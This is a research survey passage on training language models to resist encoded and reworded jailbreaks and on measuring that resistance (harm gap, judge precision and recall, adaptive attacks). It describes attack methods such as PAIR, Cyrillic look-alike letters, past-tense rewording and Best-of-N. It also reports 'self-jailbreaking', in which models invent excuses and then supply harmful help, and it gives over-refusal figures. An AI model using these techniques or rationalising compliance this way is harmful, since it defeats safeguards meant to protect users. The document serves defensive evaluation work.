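PAIR, the rewording attack, remained effective. Most of its successes involved invented roles or scenarios, so Wang, Qin and colleagues added an extra guideline about these before each prompt. PAIR's success rate then fell to 14% on the 8B model and 4% on the 70B model, while the same guideline barely helped the models trained only on refusals. This makes SRG easy to patch, although the researchers wrote the guideline after seeing which attacks had worked.

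The researchers also trained versions of an 8B model with parts of the guidelines missing. Step-by-step reasoning alone cut Self Cipher's success rate from 50% to 2.5%, but did almost nothing against the shared templates, which still succeeded 30% of the time. Adding reflection and scoring lowered that to 11%, and making the model base its answer on the score lowered it to 4.5%. In one example from the version without this last step, the model gave its reasoning a safety score of 0 and then supplied the harmful answer. Training a model to reason about safety is evidently not enough unless the model also learns to base its answer on that reasoning.

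SRG did not reduce general ability. Average scores on coding, maths and tool use rose slightly, from 49.1% to 51.4% for the 8B model and from 73.5% to 76.2% for the 70B model. However, the tests didn't include harmless requests that sound alarming or come in odd formats, so some of the resistance could be over-refusal.

The researchers acknowledge that SRG does worse than the best existing methods on some attacks. On Llama 3 8B, persuasion attacks succeeded 26% of the time after SRG, compared with 4% for circuit breakers and 2% for latent adversarial training. They attribute this to two choices. Their guidelines covered only reasoning patterns, not matters such as the user's intent, and they left out reinforcement learning because of its cost. They suggest combining SRG with the methods that train on activations, which seems sensible since the two change different things.

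### How little data it takes

Training a model to reason about safety can take little data and computing time. Wang and colleagues used STAR-1, the data set of 1,000 harmful requests with policy-based reasoning, to fine-tune five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made these by training smaller models on the output of its R1 model. Fine-tuning an 8B model took 45 minutes on eight mid-range GPUs. The share of safe responses rose by an average of 40 percentage points across four tests, while scores on maths, science and coding fell by 1.1 points.

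The gain shrank as models grew, from 54.5 points for the smallest to 27.7 for the largest, mainly because the larger ones started out safer. The quality of the training data mattered more than its quantity. Two of the models gave safe responses about 71% of the time when trained on a rival data set of 40,000 examples, whose reasoning doesn't cite specific rules, compared with 90% and 93% when trained on STAR-1.

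Deleting the reasoning from STAR-1 and training on the answers alone gave more mixed results. Without the reasoning, the 1.5B reasoning model's safety rate was 54.1% instead of 90.3%, but the difference for the 8B model was only five points. Ordinary chat models, which don't reason before answering, did better when trained without the reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B reached 97.7% without it and 91.4% with it. Wang and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar style of reasoning disrupted safety behavior the chat models had already learned. This could explain why reasoning helped so much in SRG, which started from base models that had no such behavior to disrupt. But these tests contained only harmful requests, so a chat model that had learned to refuse almost everything would also have scored well.

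SafeKey uses the same 1,000 examples, along with the 915 harmless ones that Wang and colleagues wrote to reduce over-refusal, and tries to make the model act on its own restatement of the request. Zhou and colleagues noticed that the sentence right after the restatement usually settles the outcome. If the model remarks there that the request is worrying, the response tends to be safe, and if it starts on the task, the response tends to be harmful. They therefore added two terms to the ordinary fine-tuning loss:

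$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{head}}+0.2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$$

For the head loss, two small classifiers predict whether the request is safe. One uses the model's activations on both the request and the restatement, and the other uses only those on the restatement. Training adjusts the model as well as the classifiers, so its activations signal danger more clearly. For the mask loss, the model has to produce the decisive sentence from its restatement alone, with the original request hidden. The developer adds both losses after 60% of training, because adding them earlier interfered with ordinary learning, and discards the classifiers once training ends.

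Of all these methods, the mask loss comes closest to decoding first and judging afterwards. With an encoded request, it would force the model to decide from the decoded text and ignore how strange the original looked, which might also reduce over-refusal. Nobody has reported trying this. In SafeKey's tests, the mask loss alone lowered the rate of harmful responses by an average of only 1.7 points, and the classifiers accounted for most of the improvement.

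| | STAR-1 | SafeKey |
|---|---|---|
| Safety data | 1,000 harmful requests | The same 1,000, plus 915 harmless ones |
| Models | Five, 1.5B to 32B | Three, 7B to 14B |
| Safety gain | Safe responses up 40 points | Harmful responses down 9.6 points on four harder tests, compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same data |
| General ability | Down 1.1 points | Up 0.8 points from the original models |

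The safety figures aren't comparable. Wang and colleagues' 7B model gave harmful responses to 12.4% of jailbreak prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, according to Meta's Llama Guard. When Zhou and colleagues trained a similar model on the STAR-1 examples and the harmless ones, GPT-4o rated 42% of its responses to prompts from the same collection as fully harmful. The extra harmless examples probably explain some of the difference. But Zhou and colleagues also judged the model's reasoning, which can include harmful detail even when it ends in a refusal.

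SafeKey reduced the 42% to 22.4%. It was less effective against attacks spread over several messages, which still succeeded 31% to 40% of the time, and it increased over-refusal. The 7B model answered 70.4% of safe but alarming questions after SafeKey, compared with 77.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same data. Zhou and colleagues argue that such questions are rare in practice, which is probably true for most users but not for security analysts or content moderators. Neither project reports separate results for encoded requests.

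### Unsafe habits from the base model

A model fine-tuned on another model's reasoning may keep some of its old behaviour. Pathmanathan and Huang tested this in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (April 2026), with seven reasoning models as teachers and six smaller models as students. The teachers were shown the rules when they wrote their safety reasoning, and the students trained on that reasoning without seeing them.

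A larger or safer teacher didn't always produce a safer student, but a weak teacher could make the student much less capable. A 14-billion-parameter student lost about half its general ability after training on reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

The students also answered inconsistently. When the researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request, many requests that had first received a harmful answer received a safe one in more than half of the samples. The model's confidence did not reliably indicate which responses were safe. Choosing the response the model was most confident in raised attack success rates by 46% to 87%.

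The researchers found a better signal by comparing the trained student with the model it had been before training. They ran both on the same prompt and response and measured how similar their activations were at the last token:

$$\text{sim}=\frac{h_{\text{trained}}\cdot h_{\text{base}}}{\lVert h_{\text{trained}}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

Harmful responses tended to have higher similarity, which suggests that they come from behaviour the student already had and the new training did not replace. The remedy is to generate eight responses and keep the one with the lowest similarity. With activations from layer 12, this cut attack success rates by an average of 28.2% on a set of role-play jailbreaks called DAN, 31.3% on WildJailbreak and 35.4% on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of plain harmful requests. These cuts are relative, so a 28.2% cut would lower a success rate of 20% to about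 14%. After reinforcement learning, the cuts were 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0%, so that stage had not removed the problem.

Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by 11.4%, enough to turn a score of 60% into about 53%, and scores on school maths problems fell by 7.6%. Pathmanathan and Huang describe this loss of general ability as minimal, which seems to understate it. Picking the response least like the base model evidently discards some of the base model's knowledge. The selection also gave almost no extra protection against PAIR, although the safety reasoning had already cut PAIR's success rate from 68% to 18% on one of the two students tested.

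All the student models were fairly small and learned from reasoning that wasn't their own. In OpenAI's version, the model learns from its own reasoning, which may leave less of a mismatch. Inconsistency matters for encoded requests because attackers can try again. If a model declines a request 90% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries seven times has a better than even chance of succeeding.

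### Models that argue themselves into complying

Reasoning can also undo safety training that was working. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied nine reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Before their training in maths, science or code, the underlying chat models gave harmful help on fewer than 5% of StrongREJECT's 313 requests. Afterwards, the rates ranged from about 60% to 95%. (The researchers counted any answer with at least one useful detail, so these figures include some fairly mild ones.)

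In many of these cases the model came up with its own justification for helping. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details from a shop, one model noted that this was a serious crime, then supposed that the user might be a security professional testing defences, though the user hadn't said so, and wrote the plan. Other models decided that a request was hypothetical or for a story, or that the user might live somewhere with different laws. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking, and they found it in roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful responses, depending on the model.

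The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of these cases, their reasoning correctly identified the request as harmful or illegal, and three of the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe when asked directly. The excuses didn't come from the training data. For one model whose 1,000 training examples are public, the researchers searched the examples for typical phrases such as "maybe the user" and found none.

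To test whether the excuses cause the harmful answers, Yong and Bach identified two directions in one model's activations. One tracks the model's readiness to comply, and the other tracks its assessment of the request's harmfulness. Across 102 examples, a self-jailbreaking sentence raised the compliance score by 3.1 on average and lowered the harm score by 2.9. When they made the model rewrite the sentence without the excuse, neither score moved much. Pushing the activations back towards "harmful" right after the excuse also brought back refusals. These results are good evidence that the excuses partly cause the harmful answers, at least in that model.

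Adding just 50 examples from STAR-1 to the model's 1,000 reasoning examples cut its rate of harmful help on StrongREJECT from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss in maths or science. The model also held up fairly well against attacks it hadn't trained on. The success rate of requests in the past tense fell from 88.6% to 16.8%, and that of WildJailbreak prompts fell from 90.7% to 19.7%. Using all of STAR-1 barely improved the WildJailbreak result for a Llama model, so Yong and Bach conclude that the examples need to include attacks as well as plain harmful requests.

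However, about 37% of the new model's safe responses still contained an excuse for complying, even though the model then refused. Its compliance score had fallen, which suggests that training made it less willing to help with such requests without improving its reasoning about them. A general fall in willingness would show up as over-refusal, which the published tests of this model don't measure, since they cover only maths, science and harmful requests.

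Self-jailbreaking is a particular danger for a model that decodes before it judges, because people do set ciphers as puzzles, and the model could easily use that innocent explanation to justify helping. Training examples with encoded requests should therefore include reasoning that considers the innocent explanation and rejects it when the decoded text doesn't support it, alongside harmless examples where the explanation is correct.

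### What the extra reasoning costs

Refusal training adds no computation when the model is in use, but safety reasoning adds text to every response. If a model writes 200 tokens of safety reasoning before a 400-token answer, it writes 50% more. Nearly all of the added computation goes to harmless requests, because most requests are harmless and refusals are short. The user also has to wait for the reasoning to finish. A model that already reasons about every request adds less text, because it would restate the request anyway and needs only a few sentences about the rules.

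Decoding can slow the model down. Converting a message letter by letter, as o1 did, might use four tokens per letter, so a 100-letter message would need about 400 tokens, compared with perhaps 25 for the same message in plain English. Few requests need such decoding. Choosing the best of eight responses, as Pathmanathan and Huang propose, takes far more computation, because the model has to write eight responses to every request and the developer has to run a second model to compare them.

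Models seem to resist attacks better when they reason more. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes experiments that varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned under several kinds of attack. In many cases the attack's success rate fell as reasoning increased, often to nearly zero, even though the models had not been trained against those attacks.

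An important exception was an automated attacker whose success rate on StrongREJECT didn't fall when the model reasoned for longer. Some requests in that benchmark are acceptable in certain circumstances, and the attacker found contexts in which OpenAI's own rules allowed an answer. Longer reasoning can't help when the model correctly applies the rules to a false story. Attackers could also sometimes get the model to skip its reasoning or waste it.

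In other tests, attacks succeeded more often as the model reasoned more, and only later less often. OpenAI attributes the initial rise to the model needing some reasoning to do what the attacker wants, such as solving a maths problem before giving a deliberately wrong answer. The same could happen with ciphers. A model that reasons too briefly can't read the message. With a little more reasoning it can read and answer it, but it checks the request against the rules only if it reasons for longer still. A developer who shortens the reasoning to save money could then end up with a model that can decode harmful requests but is bad at declining them.

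## Testing whether the resistance is real

A trained model can get a 99% refusal score on harmful requests in some encoding for different reasons. It may decode the requests and refuse them because they are harmful, as its developer hoped. But it may also refuse everything in that encoding, or send back gibberish that the scoring program counts as a refusal.

Zhang and colleagues built a test that can tell these cases apart and ran it on four open chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Tülu 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

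### Six cells and the harm gap

The requests came from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark that pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same theme. Because of the pairing, a model can't separate the two halves by subject alone. Each model received every request in three forms:

- plain text
- plain text inside the attack template, which tells the model that what follows is encoded
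- the same template with some of the request's letters replaced by Cyrillic look-alikes

That makes six cells of 100 prompts each. For each form, the harm gap is the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on the matched harmless ones:

$$\Delta=r_{\text{harmful}}-r_{\text{harmless}}$$

The harm gap is 1 for a model that refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and 0 for a model whose refusals don't depend on the content of the request, such as one that refuses everything or nothing. Each table entry gives the figure for plain text first, then the figure for look-alike letters.

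| Model | Refusal rate, harmful requests | Refusal rate, harmless requests | Harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.10 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.11 → 0.30 | 0.81 → 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.16 → 0.48 | 0.79 → 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.38 → 0.91 | 0.01 → 0.63 | 0.37 → 0.28 |

In plain text, Llama refuses 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, a harm gap of 0.82. With look-alike letters, it refuses 99% of both, so the gap is 0 and its refusals no longer depend on whether a request is harmful. Qwen has almost the same gap in plain text, but its gap with look-alike letters is still 0.61.

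A test that used only harmful encoded requests would score Llama at 0.99 and Qwen at 0.91, making Llama look slightly safer. All four models score within 0.08 of each other on that test, but they differ by up to 0.57 on the same requests in plain text and by 0.69 on harmless encoded requests.

Encoding the requests raised Mistral's refusal rate from 38% to 91% for harmful requests, but also from 1% to 63% for harmless ones. Much of the apparent gain in safety therefore probably comes from refusing text that looks odd. A test that used only harmful requests would miss this and make Mistral look especially safe.

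Few people have an innocent reason to replace Latin letters with Cyrillic look-alikes, so a developer could reasonably decide to refuse all such text. Zhang and colleagues take no position on that. But if the training was meant to teach the model to decode a request and judge it, only the harm gap can show whether it worked.

### The template or the letters

An encoded attack both adds a template and alters the text. The cells with the template around plain text separate the effects of these two changes. Zhang and colleagues reran all six cells, so the figures differ slightly from those above.

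| Model | Plain harm gap | With template | With template and look-alikes | Lost to the template | Lost to the letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.83 | 0.16 | −0.01 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.12 | 0.21 |

A template announcing that the request was encoded made Llama refuse most harmless requests, which removed most of its harm gap even with no letters changed. The template had a similar but milder effect on Tülu, and changing the letters reduced Tülu's gap by too little to distinguish from chance. Qwen's gap shrank only when the letters were changed.

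The two problems need different training data. Llama's developer would add harmless requests in the attack template, while Qwen's would add harmless requests in the encoding itself. Most tests compare plain text with encoded text, which doesn't show a developer which kind to add.

### What a full training pipeline changed

The four models differ in their data, training methods and base models, so comparing them can't show what caused their results to differ. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers released a version after each stage of post-training: supervised fine-tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

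| | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, harmful | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Plain, harmless | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Plain harm gap | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Encoded, harmful | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Encoded, harmless | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Encoded harm gap | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| Shortfall | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

From the first stage to the last, the harm gap rose by 0.25 on plain text and 0.26 on encoded text. The encoded gain is clearly more than chance (95% interval 0.14 to 0.38), so training against over-refusal also improved the harm gap on encoded text. But because both gaps rose by about the same amount, the encoded gap stayed about 0.35 below the plain one.

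The middle stage, DPO, complicates this because it helped mainly with plain text, and the shortfall grew to 0.50. Reinforcement learning then raised the gap for encoded text by 0.17 but barely changed the gap for plain text. With 100 prompts per cell, this could be partly noise, but researchers should check whether reinforcement learning helps with encoded text in a way that DPO doesn't.

A test with only harmful requests would have missed the whole improvement. The refusal rate for harmful encoded requests fell from 0.99 to 0.94, a difference of five prompts. At face value, the model got slightly worse, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

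The plain-text cells mattered too. Zhang and colleagues first ran the three stages on encoded text only, where refusals of harmless requests fell, and concluded that training was gradually repairing the damage done by the encoding. They withdrew the claim after adding plain text, because refusals of harmless requests fell there as well.

All four models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and much larger ones may behave differently. Zhang and colleagues compared the models on only one encoding, look-alike letters, because no other passed their checks on all four. Llama lost its harm gap completely with that encoding, but with mathematical bold letters it refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, a gap of 0.18. The loss therefore depends on the encoding as well as the model. The researchers also chose their encodings and thresholds using the same 200 requests they report on, so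 the results need repeating on new requests.

### Checks before counting refusals

A developer can run the same six cells on a newly trained model, first checking that it can read the encoding. A decoding test on harmless text is enough to rule out encodings the model can't read at all. Measuring the harm gap also requires the two halves to be about equally readable, because otherwise a difference in refusals might only reflect a difference in comprehension. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to decode and restate both halves. In 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, the scores for the two halves were within 0.02.

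The decoding test shouldn't require an exact match. When the researchers stopped failing answers for a single wrong word, 328 answers from two models changed from "could not decode" to "decoded".

The developer then runs all six cells with the same settings and looks for echoes, which are answers that only repeat the encoded text. Zhang and colleagues instructed their refusal judge, GPT-5 mini, to count echoes and irrelevant answers as refusals. When they gave it encoded text with no answer, it recorded a refusal every time. Two other models labelled 63% and 49% of the refusals in a sample of its verdicts as echoes or irrelevant replies. Much of what this test counts as refusal is therefore a failure to answer, so there is good reason to record the two separately.

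To correct for this, they recalculate the harm gap without the echoes. If the gap changes by more than the margin of error, they don't report the result for that encoding. With full-width letters, for example, the first Tülu stage had a harm gap of 0.12 with echoes and 0.36 without them, so they left that result out. Look-alike letters passed this check easily. The check discarded encodings with large harm gaps slightly more often than others, which may make encodings look more damaging than they are.

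Faults like these tend to make a model look safer than it is. Zhang and colleagues list twelve defects in their own testing, six of which had this effect. A broken test often shows no successful attacks, and people seldom check a good result for bugs.

### When "did not refuse" counts as harm

Refusal rates don't measure how much harm a model does when it answers. The easiest way to measure that harm is to count every non-refusal as a successful attack. This works badly for encoded requests, because a confused model neither refuses nor helps.

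Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published attack that translated requests into Scots Gaelic and reportedly succeeded 43% of the time against GPT-4. Most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent. They then had five people rate 1,361 responses, covering 17 jailbreaks, and compared the ratings with those of automatic judges. A judge that searched for refusal phrases overstated harm by an average of 0.48 on a 0-to-1 scale, and its ranking of the jailbreaks correlated negatively (−0.39) with the human ranking.

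Their own judge grades how useful the answer would be:

$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A judge model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, and both ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 0.5 for being specific and 0.75 for being convincing scores 0.625. Gibberish scores close to 0, like a refusal. On average, the judge's scores were within about 0.01 of the human scores, and its ranking of the jailbreaks had a correlation of 0.85 with the human ranking.

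Simple judges were still counting failed attacks as successes in November 2026. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) tested seven open models on 250 attack prompts each, including 50 that used encodings and other obfuscations. The simpler of its judges counted an answer as a success unless it was very short or contained a listed refusal phrase. At least 80 of the 472 answers it counted as successes were refusals it missed because they used curly apostrophes, which the list didn't include. Many others were failed attempts to decode the prompt.

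When a second judge, a model that read the content of the answers, scored the attacks, the measured success rate against Llama 3.1 8B fell from 40.8% to 18.4%. Mistral replaced Llama as the most vulnerable of the seven models. The content judge found at least partly harmful material in 62.3% of answers to obfuscated requests but rated only 7.1% of them fully harmful. These figures are provisional, since a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm.

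The content judge sorted answers into harmful, partly harmful, refused and confused. These labels suit encoded requests well because a failed decoding counted as neither harm nor refusal. A developer could add a label for answers that only repeat the request.

### Checking the judge against people

A judge that reads the content can still be wrong, so the developer needs to know its precision, the share of answers it calls harmful that really are, and its recall, the share of harmful answers it catches. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) measured both for four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. The last column is derived from Gao's figures.

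| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of answers called harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The attack success rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The bottom three judges are small general-purpose models given a short instruction that Gao didn't tune, so stronger judges would probably do better. But if a paper reports a low success rate without the judge's recall, readers can't tell whether the model was safe or the judge missed the harm.

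Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by precision, which removes false alarms but does nothing about missed harm. If both figures come from answers like those in the test, the developer can correct for both:

$$\text{true rate}\approx\text{reported rate}\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

For Qwen2.5 7B, this correction turns 8% back into about 45%. The correction is unreliable when recall is very low, because a small error in recall then changes the result a lot.

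Superficial features of an answer can also mislead judges. Gao added a one-sentence refusal before answers that the judges had correctly called harmful and left the harmful text unchanged. The three general-purpose models changed their verdicts in 39% to 88% of cases, and the HarmBench classifier did so in 0.4%. The same sentence misled one of the human checkers twice. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (*Know Thy Judge*, 2025) found that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. This is a particular risk when comparing a model before and after safety training, since training often changes style.

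Automatic judges can fail badly on the output of attacks, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) documents with 6,642 human labels. The labelled answers came from attacks on four open models, and an automatic judge had already called all of them harmful. People agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a balanced subset, four other judges did little better than guessing. Judges would look better on all answers, because the sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge gets right. The labels also can't be used to measure how much harm the first judge missed, since they cover only answers it flagged.

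Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong. A rule such as Franco's, which needs four of five judges to agree, therefore gives less protection than it seems to. The developer should have people label a sample from every cell, including answers the judge passed as safe. Disguised answers have to be decoded before the judge or the people can assess them.

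### How many prompts are enough

Small tests give imprecise results. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that if 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. Many published tests use fewer than 150 prompts, and some use as few as 40.

The usual confidence interval for a rate relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of large samples follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true rates and found that with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The interval fails completely when no attack succeeds, because it then has zero width, which implies certainty. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others, which runs from 0 to 3.7% when none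 of 100 attempts succeeds.

The harm gap is less precise than either of its two rates, because it combines the errors of both. With n requests in each half, the usual interval is

$$\Delta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{harmful}}(1-r_{\text{harmful}})+r_{\text{harmless}}(1-r_{\text{harmless}})}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when both rates are 0.5. In that case, 100 requests per half give a margin of 0.14, the 200 test pairs in the example split give 0.10, and a margin of 0.05 takes about 770 pairs. When the rates are close to 0 or 1, this formula has the weakness that Bowyer and colleagues describe. For example, it gives Llama's encoded harm gap of zero a margin of only 0.03, which is probably too narrow, though not by enough to change the conclusion.

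A confidence interval doesn't account for differences in how a test is set up. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable configurations and got success rates from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, lowered the rate to 47%. A developer comparing a model before and after training should therefore keep everything else in the test the same.

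### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Even a large, well-judged test can overstate resistance if its attacks are fixed. Developers often train on published attacks and then test on the same attacks or similar ones. Beyer and colleagues show that an adversarially trained model looks more robust when the test requests resemble its training requests. Holding back a whole family of encodings from training, as in the example split, reduces this problem. But the developer still chooses that family in advance, while a real attacker looks for whatever the training missed.

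A fixed test also gives the attacker one try and no feedback. In Franco's tests, an attacker model that could react to the target model's replies did far better than fixed disguises and templates.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and tailors the attack to it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used adaptive attacks on 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers introducing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

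In an adaptive test of a model trained on encodings, the attackers would know which encodings the training covered and how the model should respond to them. They could then try other encodings or combine a disguise with a false story. The attackers should include people as well as programs, and the developer should report how many queries and hours they used. A thousand hours without a successful attack is stronger evidence of resistance than ten, though neither proves that no attack exists.

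More attempts also mean more mistakes by the judge. If a judge wrongly calls 1% of safe answers harmful, an attacker who tries 100 times on one request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives the example of Best-of-N, an attack that makes small random changes to a prompt and can try up to 10,000 times. Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack in one comparison, but it was the weakest after correction for the judge's precision. People should read the answers counted as successes before the developer reports them.

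Adaptive tests usually measure only harmful requests, so a model can score well on them by refusing everything unusual. To prevent this, the developer can also put harmless requests into the disguises the attackers invented and measure the harm gap for those disguises. These disguises are also less likely than published ones to be in the training data.

### What recent evaluations leave out

Recent evaluations cover more attacks and defences than earlier ones. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) combines 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 ways of judging answers, and tests 14 models. Xu and colleagues, whose tests of circuit breakers appear above, object to relying on attack success rate alone. They add measures such as how consistently an attack works from run to run and whether it transfers between models.

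| Evaluation | What it measures | What it omits for encoded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Refusals of harmful and harmless requests, plain and encoded | Harm done by the answers; adaptive attacks |
| Niloy and Rahaman | Harm from five kinds of attack on seven models | Harmless requests in the same disguises; human validation of the judge |
| Xu and colleagues | 13 attacks and 5 defences, with 14 measures of attacks, defences and judges | Harmless requests in the same disguises |
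| Chen and colleagues | Attack success on 342 harmful requests, and effects on usefulness | The harm gap, which a set of harmful requests can't provide |

The omission can change which defence looks best. In Niloy and Rahaman's tests, the most effective defence was a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests however the user disguises them. By their simpler judge, it cut attack success from 50% to 10% on Mistral and from 45% to 5% on Llama 3.1 8B. But they didn't measure how many harmless requests the models refused with this instruction. A warning about disguises could easily have the same effect on Llama as Zhang and colleagues' template.

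Zhang and colleagues checked 11 papers on attacks that transform the request, and two benchmarks of over-refusal, for tests of harmless requests in encoded form. Only one of the papers reported how often models rejected harmless requests in its own encodings, and the rate was as high as 40% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. The original *Jailbroken* study included only one harmless prompt as a control. Neither over-refusal benchmark contained encoded text.

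Zhang and colleagues needed 20 to 75 minutes on one GPU to run a full set of conditions on a model, so computing time doesn't explain the gap.

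## Whether the training carries over to new encodings

A developer can train a model on a few hundred encodings, but an attacker can always choose another. The training is much more useful if it also works on encodings that weren't in the data. How likely that is depends partly on how different the new encoding is from those in the data.

### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose a developer has trained a model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones when the requests are written in a Caesar cipher with a shift of three. A later request can differ from the training requests in four ways.

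| Degree | Example | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| New request | A request that wasn't in the training data, also with a shift of three | Judge a new message that it decodes in a familiar way |
| New variant | A shift of seven | Decode with a different key |
| New family | Letters reversed within each word | Decode by a different kind of rule |
| Invented rule | A code that the user makes up and explains in the conversation | Learn the rule from the prompt, then decode and judge |

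The degrees measure how far an encoding is from those in the safety training. Reversed text can be new to the safety training and still be familiar from pretraining. The model has to learn an invented rule from the conversation, because no stage of training is likely to have included it.

Success at one degree doesn't guarantee success at the next. A phrase like "generalises to unseen ciphers" could describe any of the last three rows. A model that refuses all odd-looking text would also appear to succeed at every degree, and most of the experiments below didn't measure the harm gap, which could rule this out.

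### Direct tests of refusal training

It is hard to find experiments that train a model to decline harmful requests in some encodings and then test it on others. The best-documented case of training closing a gap in a model's refusals involves a much simpler disguise, a change of tense.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) had a language model turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past. They tried each request up to 20 times and counted a success if any attempt got harmful help. The success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% on GPT-4o, and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A second judge model put the final figures at 65% and 25%. A single attempt succeeded on GPT-4o 57% of the time. Any chat model can read a question in the past tense, so trouble understanding the request can't explain these increases.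 The rate for R2D2, the model adversarially trained on added text, went from 23% to 98%, which fits the objection that searching for small changes to a plain request during training doesn't prepare a model for a rewritten one.

The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. Ordinary conversations made up the rest of the training data. The last column shows how many of 100 harmless requests on similar subjects the model refused.

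| Share of refusals in the training data | Success rate of past-tense attacks | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A result of 0% on 50 test requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, but the gap clearly closed. The training succeeded on new requests in a known disguise. Training on the past tense and testing on the future tense would have been closer to testing a new variant.

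Over-refusal rose quickly, and when refusals made up 5% of the training data, the usual rule of thumb, the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. The researchers had added ordinary conversations to the data, but no harmless questions about the past to match the harmful ones. The harmless test requests weren't in the past tense either, so the model may have refused harmless history questions even more often.

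OpenAI says that deliberative alignment carries over well to safety scenarios outside the training data. This is the most relevant claim for encodings, because a model that has learned to decode a request before judging it still has to apply that habit to encodings it hasn't practised on.

OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for this claim. The most direct test would be an ablation, which removes part of the training data to find out what depended on it. The developer would leave all encoded and non-English prompts out of the safety data, change nothing else, and test the model on both kinds. If the test included harmless encoded requests, it would show whether the training carries over to kinds of prompt it did not include.

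OpenAI's o1 models give some reason for caution. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that past-tense attacks succeeded against o1-preview 78% of the time according to one judge and 50% according to another. Summaries of the model's reasoning often included the possibility that a request was harmful, but the model then treated it as a historical question and answered it. The answers tended to be less specific than those of earlier models, so the success rates probably overstate the harm. In *On Deliberative Alignment*, thezvi notes that the jailbreaks OpenAI used in its tests targeted models without this kind of training, and expects attackers to look for new ones that work against the model's reasoning.

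The training carries over to some new disguises. Two of the safety-reasoning experiments described earlier cut the success rate of past-tense attacks to under 20% without training on them. During post-training, Tülu 3's harm gap grew about as much on text written in look-alike letters as on plain text.

### Transfer between languages

Translation is a useful comparison because, like a cipher, it changes nearly every token but keeps the meaning, and researchers have studied it much more. A language missing from the safety data is a bit like a new family of encodings, while a close relative of a language in the data is more like a new variant of a familiar encoding.

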